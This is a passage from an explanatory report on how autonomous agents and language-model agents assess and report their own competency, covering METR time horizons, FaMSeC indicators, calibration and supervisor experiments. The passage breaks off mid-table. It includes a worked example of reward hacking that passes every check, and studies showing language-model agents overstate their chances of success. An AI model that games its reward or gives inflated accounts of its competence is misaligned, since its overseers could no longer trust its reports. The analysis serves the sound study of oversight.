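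METR's update of 20 November 2026 added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best in March 2025. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, and they are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

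ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much METR's results depend on the human times. METR originally treated each time as exact, although it may come from only a few successful attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

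The doubling time is more stable than the horizon, but supervisors need it less. It describes how quickly new models improve on old ones, which is useful to forecasters, but a supervisor deciding whether to give a task to a particular model needs that model's horizon.

Difficulty for an AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates predicted held-out results better than the standard method did, but those results came from the same set of tasks, so the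 comparison gives little evidence about other work.

### Time horizons on other kinds of work

METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The human times are for people with little background on the task, such as a new employee or a freelance contractor, because real projects depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with existing code. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

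Results can change even when the new tasks are similar to the old ones. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which METR (2026) thought probably reflected a slightly different distribution of difficulty. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimated time horizons on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The doubling time was 4.8 months, fairly close to METR's results, but the horizons were much longer. GPT-5 reached 14.5 hours, about six times its METR horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, reached 37.7 hours, while its corrected METR horizon was about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A supervisor who used a model's horizon on one task set to predict its results on the other would have been badly wrong, although both sets include machine learning.

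The November update also tested tasks that require judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training methods may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that software can easily check answers in programming and mathematics, which makes both well suited to training by trial and error. It cautions that rapid progress there may not extend to work that is harder to verify. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is impressive, but it doesn't establish that a model can do a day's work that nobody can score.

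Records from inside companies offer a more realistic test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam estimated the horizons from an index that combines many benchmarks, instead of using METR's own measurements of the same models, and because some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But a gap is consistent with METR's own findings that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that performance dropped substantially when researchers assessed the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

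Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded in 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but in only about 25 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Differences in task length may explain some of this gap. Even so, a manager at OpenAI who used the 46 per cent figure for every task would check the training-run work too closely and trust the inference code too much.

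## Presenting the report to a human supervisor

The form of a report can change a supervisor's decision even when the evidence behind it stays the same. As with OpenAI's research agents, a single overall figure could mislead the dispatcher of the doughnut truck. Suppose the truck's software has computed these indicators for tonight's run:

| Indicator | Value | Scale | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.24 | −1 to 1 | Of 100 rollouts, 70 arrive on time, 20 arrive late and 10 end in robbery |
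| Solver quality | 0.90 | 0 to 2, where 1 matches the trusted solver | The planner earns somewhat less than the trusted solver would |
| Model validity | 0.30 | 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect fit | Recent logs fit the model badly |

The values and the scale for model validity are invented. FaMSeC has no general formula for model validity. The logs fit badly because the gang has bought faster motorcycles, but nobody at the bakery knows that yet.

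### Number, label or sentence

An outcome score of 0.24 will mean little to most dispatchers. An engineer who knows the formula can tell that the average run beats the standard by a modest margin, but not how many runs fail. FaMSeC's developers have usually translated the scores into verbal labels, which requires someone to choose the cutoffs between labels.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, used five labels. The same three researchers kept the labels in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* but moved the boundaries. That study used a scale from 0 to 1, which the table stretches to run from −1 to 1:

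| Label | Scores in the 2022 study | Scores in the event-triggered study |
|---|---|---|
| Very bad | Below −0.75 | Below −0.5 |
| Bad | −0.75 to −0.25 | −0.5 to −0.2 |
| Fair | −0.25 to 0.25 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Good | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Very good | 0.75 or more | 0.5 or more |

Tonight's truck is "fair" by the first set of boundaries and "good" by the second. A score from only 100 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.13, so chance could change either label. A dispatcher might see "fair" one day and "good" the next for the same truck on the same roads.

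The explanation of a label can also mislead. In the 2022 study, "fair" meant an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of the user's expectations. But tonight's truck meets its standard in 70 per cent of rollouts, and its score is close to zero because its failures, though fewer, are larger than its successes.

Words for probabilities have a similar weakness, because they leave out how high or low the probability needs to be. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66 per cent and "very unlikely" for a chance of no more than 10 per cent. In those terms, the truck is likely to arrive on time and very unlikely to lose its load. Most people would send it, but it fails both parts of the bakery's standard.

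A sentence has room for the standard, though it may not include it. Participants in the 2022 study read statements such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". This sounds natural, but it gives no time limit and no success rate, and a reader could take "good confidence" to mean either that the robot will probably succeed or that its self-assessment is reliable. The dispatcher would learn more from this:

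> In 100 simulated runs on tonight's roads, the truck arrived on time in 70, arrived late in 20 and was robbed in 10. The bakery requires at least 95 on-time arrivals and no more than 1 robbery. Recent logs do not match the simulation, so the real figures may differ.

Israelsen and colleagues argue that before giving another agent a task, supervisors think about how it is likely to behave and seldom examine its assumptions. This is a good reason to put the predicted results first and mention the model only when it may change those results.

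### Combining the indicators

The third sentence of that statement is there because the outcome score depends on the other two indicators, but not vice versa. If the model has the wrong speed for the gang's motorcycles, the outcome score will be wrong, but solver quality may or may not change.

With a poor planner, the outcome score can still be an accurate forecast, because the rollouts show what the truck will do with its present plan, but it doesn't show what the truck could achieve with a better one. Israelsen and colleagues considered the score of −1 for the unfinished policy correct but incomplete, and recommended showing at least the outcome and solver scores together. It makes sense to read model validity first, then solver quality, then the outcome.

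For indicators that depend on each other, Israelsen and colleagues suggest either listing them all, which they call a vector, or giving only the worst value. According to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, a single total could serve as shorthand that users expand when they need detail. The most obvious total is an average.

Both the worst value and an average require a common scale. The outcome score of 0.24 becomes 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and model validity is already on that scale at 0.30. Solver quality is harder to convert. Halving it gives 0.45, which looks mediocre for a planner that nearly matches the trusted one, while treating 1 as full marks gives 0.90. The engineer's choice between these conversions changes the label for the same truck. The average is 0.46 with the first, or "fair" by the boundaries of the event-triggered study, and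 0.61 with the second, or "good".

The table uses the second conversion. It compares tonight's truck with two others that have the same three values in a different order.

| Situation | Outcome | Solver quality | Model validity | Average | Worst value | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated model (tonight) | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.30 | Find out what has changed before relying on the forecast |
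| Poor planner | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.30 | Allow more computing time and assess the run again |
| Dangerous roads | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.30 | Cancel the run or choose another route |

The average hides the weak indicator, because good planning makes up for a bad model. The problem gets worse with more indicators. Four indicators at 0.9 and one at 0.1 average 0.74, which is still "good".

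The worst value at least warns the dispatcher that something is wrong, but it does not show what. It also does not show whether one indicator is weak or all of them are, which the dispatcher needs to know to choose between a delay and a cancellation. An indicator that nobody can measure well could also keep the worst value low every night, until the dispatcher learned to ignore it.

The full list shows every value but not how the values are related. A dispatcher might treat the three numbers as independent and give the two good ones more weight than the bad one. One remedy is to show the outcome forecast only when the model and the planner have each passed a minimum standard. Otherwise, the report would explain why no reliable forecast is available. Tonight's dispatcher would then see the poor fit with the logs before seeing that 70 per cent of rollouts arrived on time.

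### Before, during and after the run

Before the run, the evidence is mostly simulated, and the report can be long because the supervisor has time to read it. During the run, the supervisor has to decide whether to intervene, so the report must be short and arrive in time for that decision. It should also make clear what has changed and why. For example, "on-time arrival has fallen from 70 to 20 per cent because the bridge is closed" is more useful than a new label alone. After the run, an engineer can compare the outcome with the forecast, but the report needs to cover many runs because a single late arrival would not show that a 70 per cent forecast was wrong.

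*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* demonstrates reporting during a task. A wheeled robot had to reach a goal within 100 seconds, including time for self-assessment. The researchers put a cardboard box in its path. The surprise index fell, which triggered a new outcome assessment, and the screen showed "very bad confidence". The supervisor took over, drove the robot around the box and handed back control. The robot then reassessed itself, the screen showed "very good confidence", and the supervisor let it finish alone.

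Israelsen and colleagues list this work among their studies with human participants, and Conlon and colleagues' 2025 aircraft study cites it as support for the benefits of reporting. But the demonstration paper's first author was the only supervisor in all ten runs. The robot had no software for driving round obstacles, so taking over was always the right decision, and no run had a wrong report or omitted the report. The demonstration shows that the system works with a person at the controls. It provides no evidence about how other people would respond, and the paper recommends full studies with human participants.

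They also suggest that "fair" could mean that a supervisor should watch more closely without taking over. This would be a sensible use for a middle label if supervisors know what it means before the run begins.

### The conditions behind a statement

BAE Systems built a reporting system called MindfuL for DARPA's competency programme. According to Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust*, MindfuL gives the user statements about the conditions, the strategies the machine-learning system is using and its expected performance. It may also recommend an action, such as manual override.

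MindfuL stores earlier situations and how well the system did in them. It describes each situation by "topics", such as "dark", "rain" or "shiny", and compares the current situation with the stored ones. If the difference is statistically significant, it alerts the operator that the situation is unfamiliar. On a second screen, users can review past experiences and attach labels that people will understand.

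A statement of this kind for the truck might be: "The truck has made 40 deliveries in heavy rain and 30 arrived on time. Heavy rain is forecast tonight. Use a remote driver." Each part affects what the dispatcher can conclude:

- The record supports a success rate of about 75 per cent in heavy rain, though 40 runs leave a wide margin of error.
- The conditions show why this record is the relevant one. A much better record on dry roads would tell the dispatcher little about tonight.
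- The recommendation depends on a standard that the statement leaves out. A bakery might reject a 75 per cent success rate that a charity delivering free bread would accept. It also assumes that a remote driver would do better in the rain, which the truck's own record can't show.

An alert about unfamiliar conditions doesn't necessarily mean that the truck will perform badly. It may handle its first snowfall well and do badly in rain it has driven through many times. The cause of the alert may also be in the truck. Julia Filiberti, a scientist at BAE Systems, told Avionics International that the system could help identify degraded sensors, because their data makes familiar surroundings look new. This is useful to a mechanic, but a dispatcher who reads only "unfamiliar environment" might look for a problem on the road when the camera lens is dirty.

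Conditions matter in the same way for software agents. Suppose an evaluator reports that an AI model compromised a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The evaluator adds that the model's safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start.

With safeguards off, the test measures what the model can do. That is the relevant measure for anyone worried about a stolen model or a user who gets around the safeguards. But the result doesn't show how often a released version would refuse, so a reader can't conclude that any customer could use that version to break into a company.

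Because the test had no defenders, the result applies best to networks nobody is watching. A company's security staff might notice the intrusion and cut it off. The model might still succeed against them, but this test can't establish that.

The model started with extra access, so a reader can conclude that it can compromise the network from that position, but not that it would have succeeded from the position the evaluator intended. The error also complicates comparisons with earlier models. If one had failed on the same network, a reader would need to know whether it had the same extra access before attributing the whole difference to the newer model's greater ability.

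A success rate over "every completed run" is also conditional, because it excludes unfinished runs. If a model tends to run out of time when it gets stuck, excluding those runs will raise the rate.

It is reasonable to rate how much harm a model could do by testing it with safeguards off, but a company choosing an agent to probe its own defended network would need another test.

### Experiments with human supervisors

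The largest experiment, which Israelsen ran for his 2019 doctoral thesis, used the doughnut delivery. The participants were 255 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw 40 randomly assigned deliveries, with a map showing the truck, the gang and the destination, and decided whether to send the truck or cancel. One group received outcome reports in words, another solver quality reports, a third both, and a control group neither. The payment scheme rewarded successful deliveries, penalized robberies heavily and penalized cancellations lightly.

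According to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, having one or both reports had a strong positive effect on participants' total scores, a weaker positive effect on their trust and a negligible effect on how long they took to decide. Israelsen and colleagues add that the group with both reports did significantly better than the others. This is encouraging because it suggests that people without training can use two indicators at once without much extra time.

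Both accounts describe the effects only in words, so they don't show how many robberies the reports prevented. The solver reports may have helped by identifying dangerous roads, which is valuable but is not what a solver report is for. In the developers' road-network data, solver quality scores seem to have partly measured how difficult the roads were, and the participants' reports may have had the same fault.

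The 2022 study by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed has more detailed results. Its 155 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, guided a simulated robot across a grid of obstacles, debris and craters. They could drive it by hand, let it drive itself or abort the task. Falling into a crater ended the run. Participants began each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 if they failed, 3 if they aborted and 0.1 for each move by hand. If the only alternative was to abort, letting the robot drive gave a higher expected score whenever its chance of success was above 40 per cent. Participants could not tell from any of the five labels whether the robot's chance was above that threshold.

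The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a robot that drove well or one that chose half its moves at random. They also assigned some participants "informed" reports based on 100 simulations and others labels picked at random, to imitate a robot that is bad at judging itself. Everyone also did some tasks without a report. Participants did not know which robot or type of report they had.

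Participants failed less often with informed reports than with none. The paper reports a moderate effect of 0.22 on Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. But its chi-squared value of 19.8 for 904 tasks gives a V of 0.15, which is usually considered small. The robot's driving made a bigger difference, with a V of 0.35 between the good robot and the erratic one. Both tests treat the tasks as independent, although each person did about eight, so the results are less certain than the p-values below 0.0001 suggest.

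Participants also aborted more tasks when they had a report, so the drop in failures does not necessarily mean that more tasks succeeded. Some of the extra aborts were probably wise, but others may have stopped a robot that would have reached its goal.

Random reports could have shown whether the information in a report matters or whether any report makes people more careful. But the researchers left them out of the significance tests for failures and for trust, so the paper doesn't establish how much better informed reports were than random ones. According to the paper, the simulations behind the informed reports used the good driving policy even when the participant had the erratic robot, so these reports would often have been too optimistic.

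The clearest result is about who did the driving. The researchers measured this as:

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves)

If the robot makes 24 moves and the participant makes 6, the value is 0.6. Participants drove significantly more when the label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair" or better. The researchers found this when they analysed informed and random reports together, and they observed that participants tended to follow reports whether or not they were accurate. This is direct evidence that an inaccurate report can lead to over-reliance. A random "very good" on a map full of craters would encourage people to let the robot drive into them, while a random "very bad" on an easy map would waste their time.

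Some participants still let the robot drive after a "bad" or "very bad" report, though much less often. That might show a bias towards automation, as the researchers suggest, but it might also reflect the penalty for driving by hand, since thirty moves by hand lost as many points as aborting.

### Why more trust is not enough

In the 2022 study, participants' trust depended strongly on how the robot drove and hardly at all on what it reported. Participants whose robot drove well rated its reliability 1.0 standard deviations higher, and its capability 1.13 higher, than those whose robot drove erratically. Informed reports raised the capability rating by only about a tenth of a standard deviation and did not change either rating significantly. The tests seem to count each questionnaire several times, which should have made a significant result easier to get.

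The researchers suspect that the questionnaire partly explains this result, since participants may have rated the robot's driving without considering how well it judged its own competence. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) does report increased trust, better performance and better-informed choices about when to let the robot drive. It is also an online study of a navigation task and may draw on the same participants, so counting the two papers as separate confirmation would be unsafe.

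Even a large increase in trust would not show that the reports worked. Suppose that over 100 nights the truck would arrive safely on 60 and lose its load on 40. The invented figures below show how often a dispatcher might send it:

| Report | Sent on the 60 safe nights | Sent on the 40 dangerous nights | Total sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Reassuring but uninformative | 57 | 38 | 95 |
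| Informative | 54 | 8 | 62 |

The reassuring report would score highest in a survey of trust, but it would add 10 robberies. With the informative report, the dispatcher uses the truck less often overall, yet there are 12 more safe deliveries and 20 fewer robberies. A useful report should raise trust on nights when the truck can do the job and lower it on nights when it can't, so the average trust in a survey could easily stay the same.

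Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust in the delivery study as a sign that participants had adjusted their expectations to a difficult task, rather than simply being reassured by having a report. That may be right, and the higher scores support it. But a small average rise could also mean that participants trusted the truck slightly too much on every delivery. To tell the difference, researchers would have to ask about trust separately for the deliveries the truck could complete and those it couldn't.

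Researchers could also test understanding directly. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton et al., 2022) treats the robot's self-assessment, its communication of the result and the person's understanding of it as separate stages, each with its own measures. For the truck, they could ask a dispatcher who has read "good" how many of 100 such runs would arrive on time. If one dispatcher answers 60 and another 95, the label has failed, even if both make the right decision that night.

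The evidence for reporting also comes mainly from one research group, which developed the method it was testing. Participants made quick decisions about simulated robots for small payments, and the 2022 study gave each person only about eight tasks. This is too few to show whether people stop believing a robot after several wrong reports, or stop reading reports that are nearly always "good". Participants could also give each decision their full attention, while a dispatcher with 20 trucks may look only at the label.

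The lack of expertise may matter less than it seems. Conlon and colleagues point out that soldiers need only ten days of training to operate the small Raven surveillance aircraft, so many real supervisors won't be experts either. But those soldiers work under stress, and they could lose the aircraft or fail the mission if they make a mistake.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which examines whether embodied agents can judge their own performance reliably, cites a paper called *Self-assessment in machines boosts human trust*. Any such boost would need the same check as the Colorado results, because more trust is good only when the machine can do the task. The most useful experiment would give experienced supervisors several weeks of reports, some of them deliberately wrong, and count how often they sent a machine they should have kept back.

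## Testing whether competency reports are accurate

An evaluator who has tested a truck's driving still has to test its competency reports. A truck that loses its doughnuts every night can produce perfect reports if it always forecasts a zero chance of success, while a truck that delivers in 95 per cent of runs produces poor ones if it always forecasts 70 per cent. Israelsen and colleagues distinguish between an agent's perceived competency and its actual competency. They compare overconfident agents to people with the Dunning–Kruger effect, a bias in which people with little skill at a task overestimate their ability.

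### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the truck's forecasts are calibrated, about 80 per cent of the runs given an 80 per cent chance of success will succeed, and the same holds for every other probability it forecasts.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

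Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fₙ − oₙ)²

Here *N* is the number of runs, *fₙ* is the forecast probability of success for run *n*, and *oₙ* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1.

Suppose the truck succeeds in 6 runs out of 10. If it forecasts 0.8 every time, each success adds 0.04 and each failure adds 0.64, so the average is 0.28. If it forecasts 0.6 every time, each success adds 0.16 and each failure adds 0.36, so the average is 0.24. A forecast of 0.6 gives the lowest average of any constant forecast, so an agent can't improve its expected score by reporting anything but the true probability.

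A forecast of 0.6 every night is calibrated but doesn't help the dispatcher choose between nights. Suppose that five of the runs were on dry nights and all succeeded, while only one of the five on wet nights did. A truck that forecast 1 on dry nights and 0.2 on wet ones would also be calibrated, and its Brier score would be 0.08. The statistician Allan Murphy showed how to separate the two properties:

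Brier score = calibration error − resolution + p(1 − p)

Resolution measures how far success rates differ between runs with different forecasts, and *p* is the overall success rate.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | p(1 − p) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 every night | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 every night | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 on dry nights, 0.2 on wet nights | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

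The last term makes it risky to compare Brier scores between agents. A truck that succeeds in 5 per cent of runs can score about 0.05 by forecasting 5 per cent every night, even if it cannot tell a good night from a bad one. An evaluator should therefore compare each score with *p*(1 − *p*), the score for always forecasting the agent's actual success rate. Another useful comparison is 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50 per cent.

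A good average score can hide large errors in rare conditions. Suppose the truck makes 1,000 runs, 20 of them in storms. It succeeds in 95 per cent of ordinary runs and 20 per cent of storm runs, but forecasts 95 per cent every time. Its overall success rate is 93.5 per cent, so the forecasts look almost perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.061, compared with 0.050 for a truck that forecast the storms correctly. But its score for the storm runs alone is 0.72, and a dispatcher who trusted the forecast in a storm would lose the load four times out of five. Scoring the storm runs separately would reveal the problem but not measure it precisely, because with only 20 runs the true success rate could be anywhere between about 6 and 44 per cent. Evaluators therefore need to seek out rare conditions to test forecasts in them.

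The Brier score applies only to probabilities, so it can't directly test FaMSeC's outcome score, which runs from −1 to 1. An evaluator can instead use it to test the share of rollouts that meet the standard, but this doesn't test the predicted size of the failures, which also affects the outcome score.

### Four criteria from DARPA's programme

According to Israelsen and colleagues, DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme asked its research teams to specify metrics for four aspects of a competency assessment. The tests in the table are examples based on the truck.

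| Criterion | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the assessment capture every influence on competency? | People outside the design team introduce conditions such as a dirty lens or a flooded street, and count how many of them change the report |
| Correctness | Does it have the right effect for each influence? | Double the load, keep everything else the same, and compare the predicted fall in success with the actual one |
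| Fidelity | Does it predict competency levels accurately? | Record forecasts for several hundred runs, then check their calibration and Brier score |
| Reliability | Does the agent maintain the level it has reported? | Keep running the truck in the reported conditions for months and watch for a change in its success rate |

Coverage and correctness here concern influences on the agent's performance, unlike the two parts of FaMSeC's user-intent indicator that have the same names.

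The metrics were for agents that did not use their own reports to improve their performance. This restriction makes testing easier, because if the truck turned back whenever its forecast fell, nobody would learn whether it would have failed. A dispatcher who cancels every run with a forecast below 50 per cent causes the same problem, because those forecasts are never tested. To test them, the bakery could let some of those runs go ahead with an empty truck.

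Israelsen and colleagues cite tests for only one of the four criteria, fidelity. Cao and colleagues provide partial evidence about correctness. They found a link between broken assumptions and longer finishing times, but only for disturbances that the researchers had chosen. Conlon and colleagues provide partial evidence about reliability, since reported confidence followed changes in the terrain in their simulated deliveries. But the agent assessed itself with a copy of the simulated world that had exactly the right rules of movement and lacked only the obstacles it had not yet seen. A real robot's model would have errors in those rules too.

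Coverage is the hardest criterion to establish, because testers can find something the report misses but can confirm only that it responds to the conditions they thought of.

### Scoring forecasts from learned world models

Aastha Acharya, Rebecca Russell and Nisar Ahmed tested the accuracy of competency reports in two studies. In the first, they scored forecasts from the neural network that produced the statement of "83% confidence" about an arm pushing a ball. They also used CartPole, a standard simulated task in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. Some versions of the tasks had random noise in the actions. In one version of the ball task, the arm's strength varied between 50 and 100 per cent, and the network had no access to this value.

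The researchers compared their network with two alternatives. A Gaussian model predicts a bell curve for the next moment and has no memory of earlier ones. The other alternative is a deterministic network. Each task had 1,000 forecasts, and lower Brier scores are better:

| Task | Acharya's network | Gaussian model | Deterministic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
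| CartPole, noise | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Ball, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Ball, noise | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Ball, hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

The deterministic network forecasts only certain success or certain failure, so its Brier score is the share of forecasts it got wrong. On CartPole it was wrong 14 per cent of the time without noise and 48.5 per cent with noise, and the second result is hardly better than chance. A reader given only the average score of 0.312 would not know either error rate.

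Acharya's network had the best score in every row. It is harder to judge how good those scores are in absolute terms, because the paper doesn't report how often the agents succeeded. If the arm succeeded in 90 per cent of runs, always forecasting a 90 per cent chance of success would score 0.09, about the same as the network's average of 0.088 on the ball task.

To measure the uncertainty caused by gaps in the training data, which the first study had left out, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, trained several networks separately. Where there is little training data, the networks tend to disagree, so their disagreement indicates how unfamiliar the situation is. The task was to get the ball to its target within 30 seconds:

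| Condition | Forecast chance of success | Uncertainty from gaps in training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.6% | 0.376 bits |
| Random noise | 75.2% | 0.508 bits |
| States outside the training range | 84.3% | 0.690 bits |

A supervisor who saw only the probabilities would conclude that unfamiliar states were safer than noise, even though the networks disagreed most about them. The paper gives no actual success rates, so the forecast of 84.3 per cent may have been right. But it had the least support from data, and a competency report should show this.

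In Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, the second of the two scored studies, the researchers built both kinds of uncertainty into the forecast. Their method has four steps:

1. Train several networks to predict whole runs.
2. For each recorded run, pick one of the networks at random and subtract its prediction from what really happened.
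3. Train another network to generate differences like these, so that it learns how runs depart from the predictions.
4. To forecast a new run, take a prediction from one of the original networks and add a generated difference.

The researchers tested it on the ball task with noise and on a simulated aircraft that had to carry a payload to a target in a given time. The model did not include the payload's mass. They ran 250 scenarios for each task, then repeated the tests after training on less data (a tenth as much for the ball task).

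| Task and training data | New method | Network of the 2022 type | Gaussian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, more data | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Ball, less data | 0.061 | 0.439 | 0.539 |
| Aircraft, more data | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
| Aircraft, less data | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

The new method clearly beat the other two models, whose scores were all worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50 per cent. With less data, however, the new method's forecasts for the aircraft were barely better than 0.25.

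The network of the 2022 type did surprisingly badly, scoring 0.391 on the noisy ball task compared with 0.119 in the earlier study. To count as a success, the earlier task also required the ball to move slowly, but the paper does not explain the gap. A developer who relied on the earlier score would have expected much better forecasts. The paper also describes the new method's estimates as calibrated without showing a calibration curve, and a Brier score alone can't separate calibration from resolution.

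### How an inaccurate report can look sound

Both studies compared forecasts with outcomes in a simulator. A deployed agent usually has only its own model, so three kinds of error can go unnoticed.

The most obvious problem is that the agent judges itself with the same model that misleads it. Israelsen and colleagues concede that the data behind FaMSeC's indicators come largely from the agent's own model of the task. They draw on the psychologist David Dunning's point that people often need the same knowledge to do a task well as to notice that they are doing it badly. If the truck's model still uses the speed of the gang's old motorcycles, only real deliveries would show that the forecast is wrong, because simulated ones would rely on the same outdated speed.

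A standard can also coincide with a reward that the agent can exploit. Suppose an engineer wants the truck to keep track of the gang and adds 150 points for each time step in which the sensors locate it. The truck loses 100 points for each step on the road, so it now circles at a safe distance, gaining 50 points a step, and never delivers anything. After 40 steps it has 2,000 points, more than it could earn by driving straight to the customer in six steps.

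If the bakery's standard is a total reward of at least zero, this truck passes every test. Its outcome score is 1. The trusted solver would find the same loophole, so solver quality is close to 1. The truck predicts with certainty that it will meet the standard and always does, so its Brier score is a perfect 0. Israelsen and colleagues warn that this can happen by accident when competency standards use only rewards. The bakery would see the problem at once if it counted deliveries.

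The third error is a kind of failure that nobody thought to check for. Suppose the truck regularly blocks an ambulance entrance while it unloads. If the standard covers only time and theft, the evaluator records each of these runs as a success, and the forecasts look accurate. More test runs would only make the evaluator more confident. The bakery might learn of the problem from a complaint, or from someone who watched whole deliveries without a checklist.

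In FaMSeC, an outside evaluator sets the standard, so the agent can't lower it to make itself look competent. The indicators can also be checked against one another, so a low value for model validity is a reason to doubt a high outcome score.

Both safeguards have limits. An external standard doesn't help if the evaluator states it in the agent's own reward points. The checks between indicators work only if model validity is reliable, and there is still no general formula for model validity. Neither safeguard would reveal the blocked ambulance entrance. Israelsen and colleagues conclude that evaluators also need objective measures of how well an agent forecasts its results and how well it then performs.

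### Asking a language model for a forecast

A supervisor can ask an agent built on a language model for the probability that it will succeed. This needs no rollouts or task model, but the answer is useful only if it matches how often the agent succeeds.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately attempted the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Within the Claude family, more capable models made better forecasts, but there was no such trend among the Llama or GPT models.

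The second experiment tested whether experience helps. The researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, each to solve one programming task, and kept earlier contracts and their results in the model's input. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it failed. It had a 50 per cent chance of being able to solve each task, so a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that forecast perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

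Although the models failed half the tasks, they all continued to forecast success rates above 50 per cent. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Being more selective let it make better use of its ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, though that ability had not improved. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own forecasts, so correcting the forecasts should lead to better decisions.

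The third experiment used 499 software-repair tasks that required many steps. Each model gave a new forecast after each use of a tool. Most forecasts did not improve as the models learned more about each task, although the researchers had expected them to. All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only four models could tell success from failure significantly better at the end than after the first step. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

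### Before, during and after a coding task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment with harder tasks, in which a separate copy of each model made the forecasts. For 100 software tasks, the copy estimated the chance of success before the work started, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code. The copy could read files but not run tests. In a further condition, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

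The last row of the table is calculated from the success rates. It shows the score for forecasting each model's average success rate on every task.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Brier score before the task | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
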